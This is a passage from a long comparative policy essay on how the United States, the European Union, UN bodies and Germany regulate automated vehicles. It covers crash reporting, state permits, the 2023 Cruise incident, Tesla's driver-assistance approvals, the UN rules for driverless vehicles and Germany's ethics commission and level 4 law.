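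The slow pace has a legal cause as well as a technical one. Congress requires safety standards to be objective, and manufacturers can challenge them in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a crash standard because NHTSA had not specified its test dummy precisely enough. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that such defeats pushed the agency from writing standards towards recalls, which are easier to defend. An objective test of general driving ability is much harder to write than a dummy specification.

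### The order to report crashes

NHTSA has one binding instrument aimed at automated driving already on the road. In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, as FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* describes. The 1966 law already lets the agency demand reports by order, so it did not need a new rule. The order covers both ADS-equipped vehicles and those with level 2 systems, which a human supervises, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

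The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the changes that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report. NHTSA reasoned that its own follow-up often began several days after a report, so the one-day deadline kept company staff on call at weekends for little benefit. It estimates that the paperwork will fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

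Under the change, companies also no longer have to report a crash in which a level 2 car needed a tow truck, unless one of the serious consequences also occurred. They must still report such crashes for ADS vehicles. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the looser level 2 rule at the time and argued that the department should strengthen the programme instead.

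The public sees less of the federal crash records than the agency does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deaths in the records and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. The order also does not collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. Investigators can use them to decide where to look.

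### Three kinds of state permission

States decide whether a driverless car may operate on their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026 and finds three models. Georgia and North Carolina require only what the law already requires of other vehicles, such as registration, insurance and compliance with federal standards. Arizona and Washington also require companies to certify their own compliance to a state agency and file a plan for dealing with the police. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require official permission before the cars may operate.

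The categories are rough. Michigan falls between two of them, and Wyoming only encourages companies to notify the state. Ahsan and colleagues place Pennsylvania among the permit states, although they describe its system in their detailed comparison as self-certification with elaborate guidelines. California and Texas both issue permits, but a company would find the two systems very different.

| | California | Texas |
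|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DMV, plus the CPUC for passenger services | Texas Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Stages | Separate permission for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment | One authorization for driverless vehicles |
| Operating conditions | Permission depends on the certified operational design domain | The state defines none |
| Renewal | Carrier permit every three years; major changes need approval | None; companies report major changes within 30 days |
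| Reporting | Collision reports and regular operating data | Ordinary crash reports, with more if the authorization requires it |

Texas began requiring advance permission only in September 2025, as driverless fleets grew and safety concerns emerged. The District of Columbia had done so in 2024. Advance permission is therefore becoming more common in America, but through the states rather than the federal government.

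Texas, Arizona, Washington and North Carolina forbid local governments to regulate driverless vehicles, and California leaves them little authority to do so, so a mayor who objects to robotaxis must persuade the state.

### How regulators stopped Cruise

Regulators used most of these powers within a few months in San Francisco in 2023. On 10 August the CPUC allowed General Motors' Cruise to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

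On the night of 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to clear the road after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet with its weight on her. She survived with severe injuries.

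Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video. The department later said that it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that the Cruise staff at the meeting, who knew about the dragging, had not mentioned it.

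On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city, although no regulator there had ordered it to. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

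The federal penalties took another year. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its reports under the crash-reporting order had left out the dragging. In November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met the terms. The CPUC had meanwhile fined it $112,500. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December.

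The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the California permits hurt Cruise far more, and the DMV could take them away within three weeks because it had issued them. Texas, where Cruise also had driverless cars, had no permit to withdraw at that time. The case also shows the weakness of enforcement after the fact, since regulators depend on the company for their account of the crash. The federal fines punished the concealment because no federal standard specified what the car should have done after hitting a pedestrian.

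### Bills that Congress did not pass

Congress could have replaced much of this with a single statute, and it came closest in 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act would have required companies to submit safety assessments and raised the limit on exempted vehicles in stages to 100,000 a year. It would also have preempted state law, barring states from regulating the design, construction or performance of an ADS. The bill passed its House committee 54 to 0 and the full House by voice vote on 6 September 2017. A similar Senate bill, AV START, cleared committee by voice vote in October but never reached a floor vote. Several Democratic senators thought its safety provisions too weak, and trial lawyers feared that companies would force injured passengers into private arbitration. Supporters tried and failed to attach it to other legislation in 2018.

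A new SELF DRIVE Act appeared in the House in 2026. It would override state and local bans on automated passenger vehicles and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. In the spring, the House transport committee left the act out of its surface transportation bill. The only automated vehicle provisions it included were for trucks, and under these a federal agency could displace stricter state trucking laws. Eno judged in the summer that a law on passenger vehicles was unlikely in the current Congress, because neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption and members were facing elections.

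The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress in July for a voluntary national pilot programme that would displace state rules. The industry has wanted a national framework for years. Ahsan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which more than 93 per cent of its chief executives called such a framework the most important step towards safe deployment. States that have built their own permit systems stand to lose control, and the same dispute has arisen over state AI laws.

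Existing law contains a limited form of preemption. Where a federal safety standard is in force, a state may not apply a different standard to the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. No federal standard covers driving competence, so this provision does not displace the states' requirements. If NHTSA completes its planned rule, the rule may bring about part of the preemption that Congress has twice declined to enact, although states would probably keep control over licensing and traffic law.

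### Lawsuits

A company that meets every federal standard can still face a claim for damages, because the 1966 law expressly preserves such claims. Juries can therefore decide questions that NHTSA has left open.

Benavides v. Tesla is the most important example so far. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but allowed drivers to use it elsewhere, and had oversold what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver, who had kept a foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive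 damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The lawyers argued, in effect, that Tesla should have enforced an operational design domain, though no federal rule required this. In 2023, after a long investigation, NHTSA obtained a recall of some two million Teslas to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, but that was more than four years after the crash. The verdict is an imperfect guide to robotaxi cases, in which no human driver shares the blame.

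In the summer of 2026, the Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, sued California's DMV and other state agencies over the rules that had opened the state's roads to automated trucks. According to Eno, the union alleges that the department failed to analyse the economic and human costs properly. Kagan's account of adversarial legalism would lead one to expect this kind of challenge to the procedure behind a permissive rule.

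### How the American predictions fared

The record best supports the prediction of divided authority. Cruise answered to two state bodies, a federal safety agency and federal prosecutors, and Congress has failed twice to put one authority in charge. But the split between federal and state powers predates automated driving, so divided authority is weak evidence for a cultural explanation.

The prediction that American authorities act mostly after release holds for the federal government, apart from exemptions. It fails in California and increasingly elsewhere, since Texas and the District of Columbia have both moved to requiring permission in advance. Courts mattered less than Kagan and Axelrad's work suggests. There were lawsuits, and the Benavides verdict against Tesla was over a hundred times what regulators fined Cruise. But a motor vehicle department took Cruise off the road without a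 court order.

The theories differ on the form the rules would take. Jasanoff's expectation of existing law with few additions fits federal policy much better than the detailed binding rules that Kagan and Axelrad describe. The federal government has produced ten years of voluntary guidance, a reporting order and some amendments to equipment standards, while California has adopted detailed binding rules. Kagan's mechanism can accommodate this, because manufacturers, unions, trial lawyers and states were each strong enough to obstruct a federal statute and none was strong enough to pass one. According to Mashaw and Harfst's history, the threat of litigation can also discourage an agency from writing rules. Together these arguments explain the outcome well, but only in hindsight, since a detailed federal statute would also have counted as adversarial legalism.

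American officials prefer evidence they can measure, as Jasanoff predicted. NHTSA insists on objective tests, and it exempted Zoox based on a comparison of its vehicle's overall safety with that of a compliant car. The same preference helps explain why the competence standard is so late. If the agency finishes it, the United States will have a binding federal rule on how automated cars drive, and those cars will be an exception to Jasanoff's account of American regulation.

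## Approval before sale in the European Union and the UN vehicle rules

Since August 2022, the European Union has had a binding rule on how a driverless vehicle must drive, while NHTSA is still preparing one. European authorities apply the rule before sale and judge the manufacturer's evidence as a whole, so the EU could write it without first finding an objective, repeatable test of driving ability.

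### From application to certificate

Regulation 2018/858 sets the procedure for approving any road vehicle. The Union adopted it after Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests on cars that national authorities had approved. The regulation gave the European Commission, the Union's executive, the power to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. European regulators can therefore also act after sale, an approach usually described as American.

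Regulation 2019/2144 sets the safety requirements and defines a fully automated vehicle as one designed to move without any driver supervision. It left the technical detail to the Commission, which supplied it in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Those rules cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, such as robotaxis, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. A maker could not get approval under them for a private car that could drive itself anywhere.

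The manufacturer chooses one national approval authority and files a description of the system and its operational design domain. It also submits the results of simulations, track tests and road tests, and a safety concept that lists the hazards its engineers identified and how the design deals with each. It must also document its safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from development until the last car is out of use. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits those procedures, checks whether the simulations are credible and runs its own tests. After approval, the manufacturer must keep reporting on how the system performs in traffic.

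Regulation 2022/1426 suggests a target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. The certificate covers only the vehicle and its driving system. Each member state still decides where driverless vehicles may operate and who may run a passenger service with them. Germany has a detailed law on this.

### The cap of 1,500 vehicles

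Legislators had written many of the ordinary requirements for cars with drivers, and driverless vehicles could not meet them all. The Union therefore admitted them through its small-series scheme, which excuses a vehicle type from certain requirements as long as no more than 1,500 are registered in the Union each year. The American limit of 2,500 applies only to cars that fail a federal standard, and Waymo avoids it by keeping the steering wheel, whereas the European limit has applied to fully automated vehicles whether or not they have controls for a driver. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 3,871 cars, and if they were all of one type, registering that many in the Union would take more than two and a half years.

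The cap also slows the collection of evidence. By the arithmetic used earlier for mileage, a fleet would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate the rate that Regulation 2022/1426 suggests. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, that would take about five and a half years.

The Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out at the entrance to a car park and the car finds a space by itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, the technology was ready for large-scale production, and new UN requirements on steering and braking allowed such cars to comply with the ordinary approval rules. In exchange, the Commission added technical requirements that the car not exceed 30 km/h and not collide with anything in its path. Testers place an object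 behind a curve, on ramps and in the middle of a parking space, and the car has to detect it and stop. The manufacturer declares the smallest object the system can detect, and the authority sets the pass mark and may require further test scenarios.

The European Commission lifted the cap for valet parking with a second act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published on 2 June. It added valet parking to the list of systems that manufacturers may fit to vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Neither act changes the limit for robotaxis or driverless shuttles.

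Governments and cities want to go further. In June France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries agreed to coordinate tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026), and 39 city-led partnerships have told the Commission that they want autonomous passenger services. A pending bill would align EU approval more closely with international standards. Three European Parliament committees backed their version in early November by 105 votes to 39, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). The full Parliament is due to vote in December.

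### The driver in the Vienna Convention

A driverless car must also be legal under traffic law, which in most of Europe follows the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The parties have amended the convention twice to accommodate automation. Since March 2016 it has accepted systems that influence how a vehicle drives, if they meet UN vehicle rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. That change still assumed a driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use, if the system complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operation. This provision applies only within that country, so a robotaxi that is legal there gains no right to enter another.

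The Vienna Convention does not explain Europe's late start well. The United States never joined it, but did join the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949, which also requires a driver, and American states allowed driverless cars without waiting for an amendment. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2012 that the Geneva text probably did not prohibit them. Europe and the United States acted differently under nearly identical wording, which is better evidence of regulatory habit than if the wording had differed. Germany is a partial exception, since it passed its law on driverless vehicles a year before Article 34 bis took effect.

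### Why level 3 began at 60 km/h

UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, was the first binding international rule for level 3 driving. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation at first limited the system to 60 km/h, which made it useful mainly in traffic jams. Commentators often cite this limit as an example of European precaution.

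The original 60 km/h limit was literally precautionary, since nobody had shown that automated systems did harm at 80 km/h. But in June 2022 the same UN body raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, and it would not have relaxed the rule so quickly if it had a lasting preference for caution. There was also an engineering reason to start slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs almost five times as much road to brake to a stop from 130 km/h as from 60, and its sensors must detect obstacles correspondingly further ahead. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its level 3 system in Nevada and California, where the UN limit did not apply, it capped the speed at 40 miles an hour (64 km/h).

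The caution in Regulation 157 was not only European, since Japan led the drafting together with Germany. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where they drafted it, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but countries from every continent take part. This also counts against the European reading, though less than it may seem to, because only parties to the treaty behind the regulation could vote on it. Most parties are European, and the EU takes a common position for its members, as it did on the long list of amendments in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is a party, and Japan's role does not show that American regulators would have written the same limit.

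### Tesla and supervised driving

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets common rules for level 2 systems, including how they check that the driver is paying attention. The system Tesla sells in America as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) went beyond those rules because it handles city streets and country roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 provides an exemption for technology that existing rules do not allow. A national authority may provisionally approve such technology for its own territory if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Other member states may then accept that approval in their own territories. Approval for the whole Union requires a vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where officials represent all the member states. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing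 at least 65 per cent of the Union's population, must vote in favour.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's driver-assistance system provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after testing it for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. RDW says that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. The system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, and temporarily switches off if the driver keeps looking away. RDW also says the American and European versions differ too much for a direct comparison, so Tesla's American record is of limited use as evidence. When Tesla issued a public call to action over the approval, RDW replied that it would not affect the timetable.

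The committee discussed the system in Brussels on 5 May but did not vote. Nordic officials raised concerns about speeding, winter safety and the product's name, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026). By the summer Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed the Netherlands in approving it. An Estonian official shared the concern about speeding but told Just Auto that Estonia had approved the system because drivers remain responsible. Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, and the ETSC, a road safety organisation in Brussels, drew transport ministers' attention to the report.

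The ETSC had asked governments to wait for open deliberation and for evidence from Dutch roads (Connected Automated Driving, *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*, 2026). It also objected to the procedure in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. If the committee approves the product, Article 40 obliges the Commission to propose matching changes to Regulation 171, so a closed-door vote on one company's product becomes a decision about every company's. This criticism seems sound. California and NHTSA at least invite public comments before they change a rule or exempt a car.

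The larger states used the delay to bargain. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), France, Germany and others got Tesla to tighten its monitoring of drivers, rename the product Tesla Assisted Driving, and cut the maximum by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. France, which had opposed the earlier version and then announced its own tests, said on 4 December that it would vote yes on 15 December. Nearly a dozen countries, most of them small, have approved the system, and a rejection would invalidate all those approvals. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

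In the United States, the Benavides verdict against Tesla came six years after the crash, whereas European officials obtained changes before most Europeans could use the newer system. Oddly, their compromise still means that the authorities may approve a product that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 10%.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among their supporters. The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. Both rely more on the manufacturer's procedures, arguments and continued monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative explained in the session reports reproduced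 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

A manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use on the road, with regular independent audits. It must then show in a safety case that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real traffic. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that authorities may question the simulations and demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests.

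Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder for the driving system. Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of its 2023 crash. Regulators who can retrieve a recorder's data in a standard format would depend less on the company's account.

The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than that of the average human driver, since crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The text's requirements are qualitative, with no numerical threshold. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system must reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid.

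Regulation 157 makes such a standard precise for one situation, when another car cuts in. Its guidance describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres. If the model driver could have avoided the crash, the system should avoid it too. Nobody has a comparable model for a child running between parked cars or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, so the safety case has to cover those situations by argument.

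How strict the rules are will depend largely on guidance that the delegates were still revising in September. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers matters such as how to describe an operational design domain and when to trust a simulation. Basic definitions were also unsettled in the spring. The group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question.

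WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is amending its own standards for the same purpose, one at a time. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, although a new UN regulation normally takes about half a year, as Regulation 157 did.

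### Why there are two instruments

WP.29 works under two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries adopt UN Regulations, and each party chooses which ones to apply. A country that applies a regulation must recognise the approvals that other parties grant under it, so a manufacturer can obtain approval once and sell in many markets, an advantage that the European Commission (2025) stresses. Regulation 185 was adopted under this treaty, which suits countries with type approval. The EU, Japan and Britain are parties, but the United States, Canada and China are not.

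Automated driving makes mutual recognition harder. A headlamp works the same way in Lisbon and Tokyo, but traffic rules differ, so an authority that approves a driving system is also vouching for its behaviour on foreign roads. An April 2026 proposal on lane-keeping systems would require manufacturers to document compliance with each territory's traffic rules, and the approving authority to notify other authorities at least 30 days in advance. Industry associations opposed the compulsory notice, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

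The 1998 Agreement exists for countries that cannot accept foreign approvals because they issue none themselves. Its global technical regulations contain requirements but leave each country to decide how to enforce them, so they suit both self-certification and type approval. The parties adopt them by consensus, so a single objection can block one. A party is then expected to start its national procedure for adopting the regulation in whole or in part. If it concludes that it cannot adopt it, it must notify WP.29 in writing and give the reason, as NHTSA explained when it asked for comments on the draft. A party may also keep stricter rules of its own.

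A country that applies Regulation 185 has to let in vehicles that a foreign authority has approved, while the United States only has to begin a procedure, which it may end with a letter. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its own law. One obstacle is that federal law requires objective standards, whereas a safety case is an argument that officials must judge. China has moved faster. Its representative said in January 2026 that the country's own regulation was based on the draft, with more detailed provisions added, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

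### The European predictions and the joint vote

Vogel's later work predicts that the Union will restrict products before sale, as it does with every driverless vehicle. This is weak evidence for his theory, because the Union approved cars this way long before they could drive themselves. The differences within the Union are more informative. Self-parking cars at 30 km/h may be sold in unlimited numbers, robotaxis are still subject to the cap, and Tesla's supervised system reached a group of countries on provisional approvals. Wiener's team, which expects precaution to depend on the risk, predicts this pattern better than Vogel does.

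Another prediction, that the Union would make uniform, binding rules itself, was only partly right. The rules are binding, but they are uniform only for the vehicle. Traffic law and passenger licensing remain national, and for eight months Tesla's system has been legal in some member states and illegal in others. A growing share of the technical content also comes from WP.29. Kagan and Axelrad's prediction of negotiation and few lawsuits was more accurate, since officials and Tesla settled most of their differences by bargaining around a committee.

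Jasanoff expects Europeans to accept qualitative judgement where Americans want numbers. The safety case and the competent driver fit that description, though Regulation 2022/1426 also suggests a death rate. But the American delegation helped to write the same qualitative text and said it was proud of it, which is difficult for her theory to explain. When no adequate test existed for a system, engineers and officials from both sides turned to the same kind of argument. The contrast reappears only when countries bring the text into their own law, because American law requires objective standards.

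Joint adoption is weaker evidence against theories about procedure. Rival systems could agree because the global text leaves out who decides, whether they decide before or after sale, and who hears disputes, which are the features that Kagan and Vogel compare. The vote also committed countries to very little if they do not have to recognise foreign approvals. Domestic decisions will be better evidence, above all whether NHTSA uses the UN method in its competence standard and how soon the Union opens its mass market to robotaxis under Regulation 185. The Commission took about 20 months after Regulation 171 entered into force to add it to the list for unlimited production. At that pace, the cap on robotaxis would last into 2028.

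## Germany's ethics commission and its autonomous driving law

Germany passed a national law on driverless vehicles in 2021 without waiting for UN or European Union rules. A government commission had published ethical rules for the cars' software four years earlier.

### A commission chaired by a constitutional judge

Alexander Dobrindt, then transport minister, appointed the commission in 2016 to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists 14 members, including Di Fabio. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the heads of the consumer federation and the ADAC motoring club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. No member came from a cyclists'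 or pedestrians' organisation, although several of the commission's rules are meant to protect these groups.

The full commission met five times, starting in September 2016, while five working groups drafted the text. Members questioned outside experts and rode in experimental cars. On 20 June 2017 Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented 20 rules.

Most of the commission's rules address issues other than crashes in which somebody must die. Authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. Introducing the technology may even be a moral duty, but forcing people to use it would be questionable. Manufacturers must keep improving cars they have already sold, and vehicle keepers and users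 decide who receives their data. It must always be clear whether the human or the system is driving.

### The rules on unavoidable crashes

Rules 7 to 9 deal with dilemmas, in which the car can only choose whom or what to hit.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew the rule could lead to bad outcomes, since a car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian may cause an oil spill, and damage to the power supply could endanger a whole city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it now and it leads to the right decision in most cases.

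Under rule 8, nobody can write a standard for a genuine choice between one life and another. A driver who kills one person to save several breaks German law but may escape blame, because a court judges the particular circumstances afterwards. A programmer has to decide for every case in advance, so the commission doubted that this leniency could be written into code.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, which means accepting one death in order to prevent several. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. The people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

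The ban on offsetting comes from constitutional law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners that were about to be used as weapons. The Constitutional Court struck down this power in 2006 because the state would have been using innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this reasoning, but said legislators should follow it.

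### One person or three

Suppose a driverless taxi rounds a bend and there are three people in its lane. It cannot stop in time, and it can avoid them only by swerving onto the pavement, where one person is standing.

Rule 7 does not settle the case, because there are human lives on both sides. Under Rule 9, the software may not spare the person on the pavement because she is a child, or hit the three because they are old. The ban on offsetting also seems to rule out steering onto the pavement, since that would sacrifice one person to save three. A second reason not to hit her is that she has no part in the risk. On this reading, the taxi brakes as hard as it can and hits the three.

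The sentence on general programming suggests the opposite. The commission argued that software written to minimise victims differs from shooting down an airliner, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared such software with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who cannot be identified but is in everybody's interest beforehand. If a car must hit either a group of three or a single person, and four people are equally likely to be in any of the four positions, each has a three in four chance of being hit under a policy of hitting the group. Under a policy of hitting the single person, the chance is one in four, so all four should prefer that policy before the event.

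But the commission accepted this argument only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, and that condition is hard to meet. Under the second policy, people who usually walk alone would be hit more often, and people who walk in groups less often. The equal chances in the example are probably a false assumption about how people use streets.

If the taxi is instead sliding on ice and will hit either one person on the left or three on the right, all four are already in danger. The commission thought it reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people in this case, but it could not reach full agreement and recommended further study. So the answer depends on whether the single person was in danger before the car acted. That distinction suits a human driver, who either stays on course or leaves it. But driving software chooses among many possible paths several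 times a second, so someone must decide which path counts as doing nothing before the distinction can be applied.

### What parliament kept

The commission's rules came too late for Germany's first statute on automated driving. Parliament had already passed an amendment to the Road Traffic Act for level 3 cars, and it took effect on 21 June 2017, the day after the report appeared, as Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) pointed out. The amendment lets drivers turn their attention away from the road while the system is on. They must take over when it prompts them or when they ought to notice that it is operating outside its intended conditions. The car stores its position and the times when control passed between driver and system, so that a court can later find out which was driving.

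For years nobody could use this law. An official evaluation in April 2021 found no car registered under it because the international technical rules it relied on had not been ready in time, according to *Ordinance for autonomous vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr.

The act for level 4 vehicles took effect in July 2021, almost unchanged from the government's draft. The act uses the commission's work. It requires a driverless vehicle to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If the system cannot avoid harm to one of several legally protected interests, it must take into account how important each is and rank human life highest. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

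Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, compared the statute with the commission's rules. Lütge had been a member of the commission, so the paper is partly an insider's account. It finds the act clearly in the commission's tradition but less detailed on unavoidable crashes. The act does not define personal characteristics, so a court might have to decide whether crossing against a red light is one. It also has no provision on the number of victims. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act follows the Constitutional Court and forbids offsetting victims against one another, but they want parliament to say so clearly because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide. In the taxi example, the statute rules out choosing by age but otherwise gives the manufacturer less guidance than the commission did. The legal scholar Kirchmair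 (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

Parliament also passed over the commission's less prominent proposal for an independent public agency to study accidents and collect lessons from them. The act instead lets the KBA demand the vehicles' data for purposes that include accident research. Because the KBA also approves the vehicles, it may be reluctant to find that its own mistake contributed to a crash.

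### A human in place of the driver

The act gives driverless vehicles a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres remotely but does not have to watch the car constantly. If the car could only continue by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a parked lorry blocks the lane beside a solid line, it must stop in the safest place it can reach and turn on its hazard lights. It then proposes manoeuvres, and the supervisor can approve one. German law thus gives a human the decision in a situation almost identical to one that NHTSA used in 2016 as an example of an ethical choice for a company's software.

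The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor prescribes and must not carry it out if doing so would endanger people. It must also stop if it loses its radio link or reaches the edge of its approved area. Passengers can switch the system off themselves.

Liability has changed less. The keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle, is liable for the damage it does even without fault, and a software failure is normally no defence. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries, double the ordinary limit. The supervisor pays only if negligent. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), finds that this protects victims well, but that insurers who try to recover the money from the manufacturer often fail because they cannot prove a specific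 software fault without access to the data.

### Four permissions, and few regular services

An ordinance of June 2022 filled in the procedure for level 4 vehicles. *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, by the lawyer Kizilirmak (2026), explains that a commercial robotaxi service needs an operating permit for the vehicle, approval of the operating area, ordinary vehicle registration and a passenger transport licence. Authorities in the 16 states decide on operating areas, and the statute does not prescribe what an area must look like. The ministry published non-binding guidelines for assessing these areas in 2024, but companies still worry that procedures will differ between states, as they do in the United States.

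According to the Bundestag's research service, no vehicle had a level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026, almost five years after the act. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had allowed about 250 vehicles to be used for testing level 3 or level 4 functions, and had approved two level 3 systems for sale, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Buyers paid about €6,000 extra for either system. Both companies announced early in 2026 that they would drop the feature because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.

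Testing has expanded since then. In July the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA opened test rides to selected residents of Hamburg (MOIA 2026). In August the Chinese company Momenta obtained a nationwide level 4 testing permit (Huang 2026). Waymo plans to test in Munich and to open a commercial service towards the end of 2027. Kizilirmak observed in September that Germany still had no regular service comparable to those in American and Chinese cities.

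The law is only part of the reason for this gap. Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave up level 3 for commercial reasons, although it was legal. The companies and associations in the parliamentary study complain mainly about rules that differ between countries and the EU's cap on the number of vehicles, and less about German law. MOIA, however, criticises Europe's dense regulation and sees the leaner American and Chinese approach as an advantage. No company in the study names the ethical clauses as an obstacle.

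### Sharing risk among road users

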